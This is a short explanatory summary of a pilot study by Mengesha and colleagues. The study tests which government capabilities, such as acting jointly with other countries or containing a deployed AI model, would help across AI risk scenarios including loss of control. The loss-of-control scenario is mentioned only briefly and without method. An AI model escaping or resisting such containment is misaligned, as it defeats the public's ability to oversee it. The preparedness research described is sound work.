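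Planning for only one or two scenarios is risky. Influenza topped Britain's list of pandemic risks for years, and the country's plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore built a varied set of AI risk scenarios in four groups: loss of control, the concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each group they varied three features, including whether anyone intended the harm. They then asked whether particular government capabilities would help in each scenario, what side effects those capabilities might have, and whether officials could improvise them in time.

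The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and each was rated by only one or two members of the team, so the results are best treated as an illustration. The ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries was useful in most scenarios. The power to contain an AI model already in use was needed less often but was more likely to be decisive. Officials could probably have improvised only one of the 13 capabilities during an emergency.

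The ranking of capabilities stayed much the same under most of the decision rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried. If a larger panel of experts found the same, governments could start with the highest-ranked capabilities while still debating the risks. As inexpensive first steps, Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking whether officials already have working contacts with AI developers, computer companies and foreign regulators.
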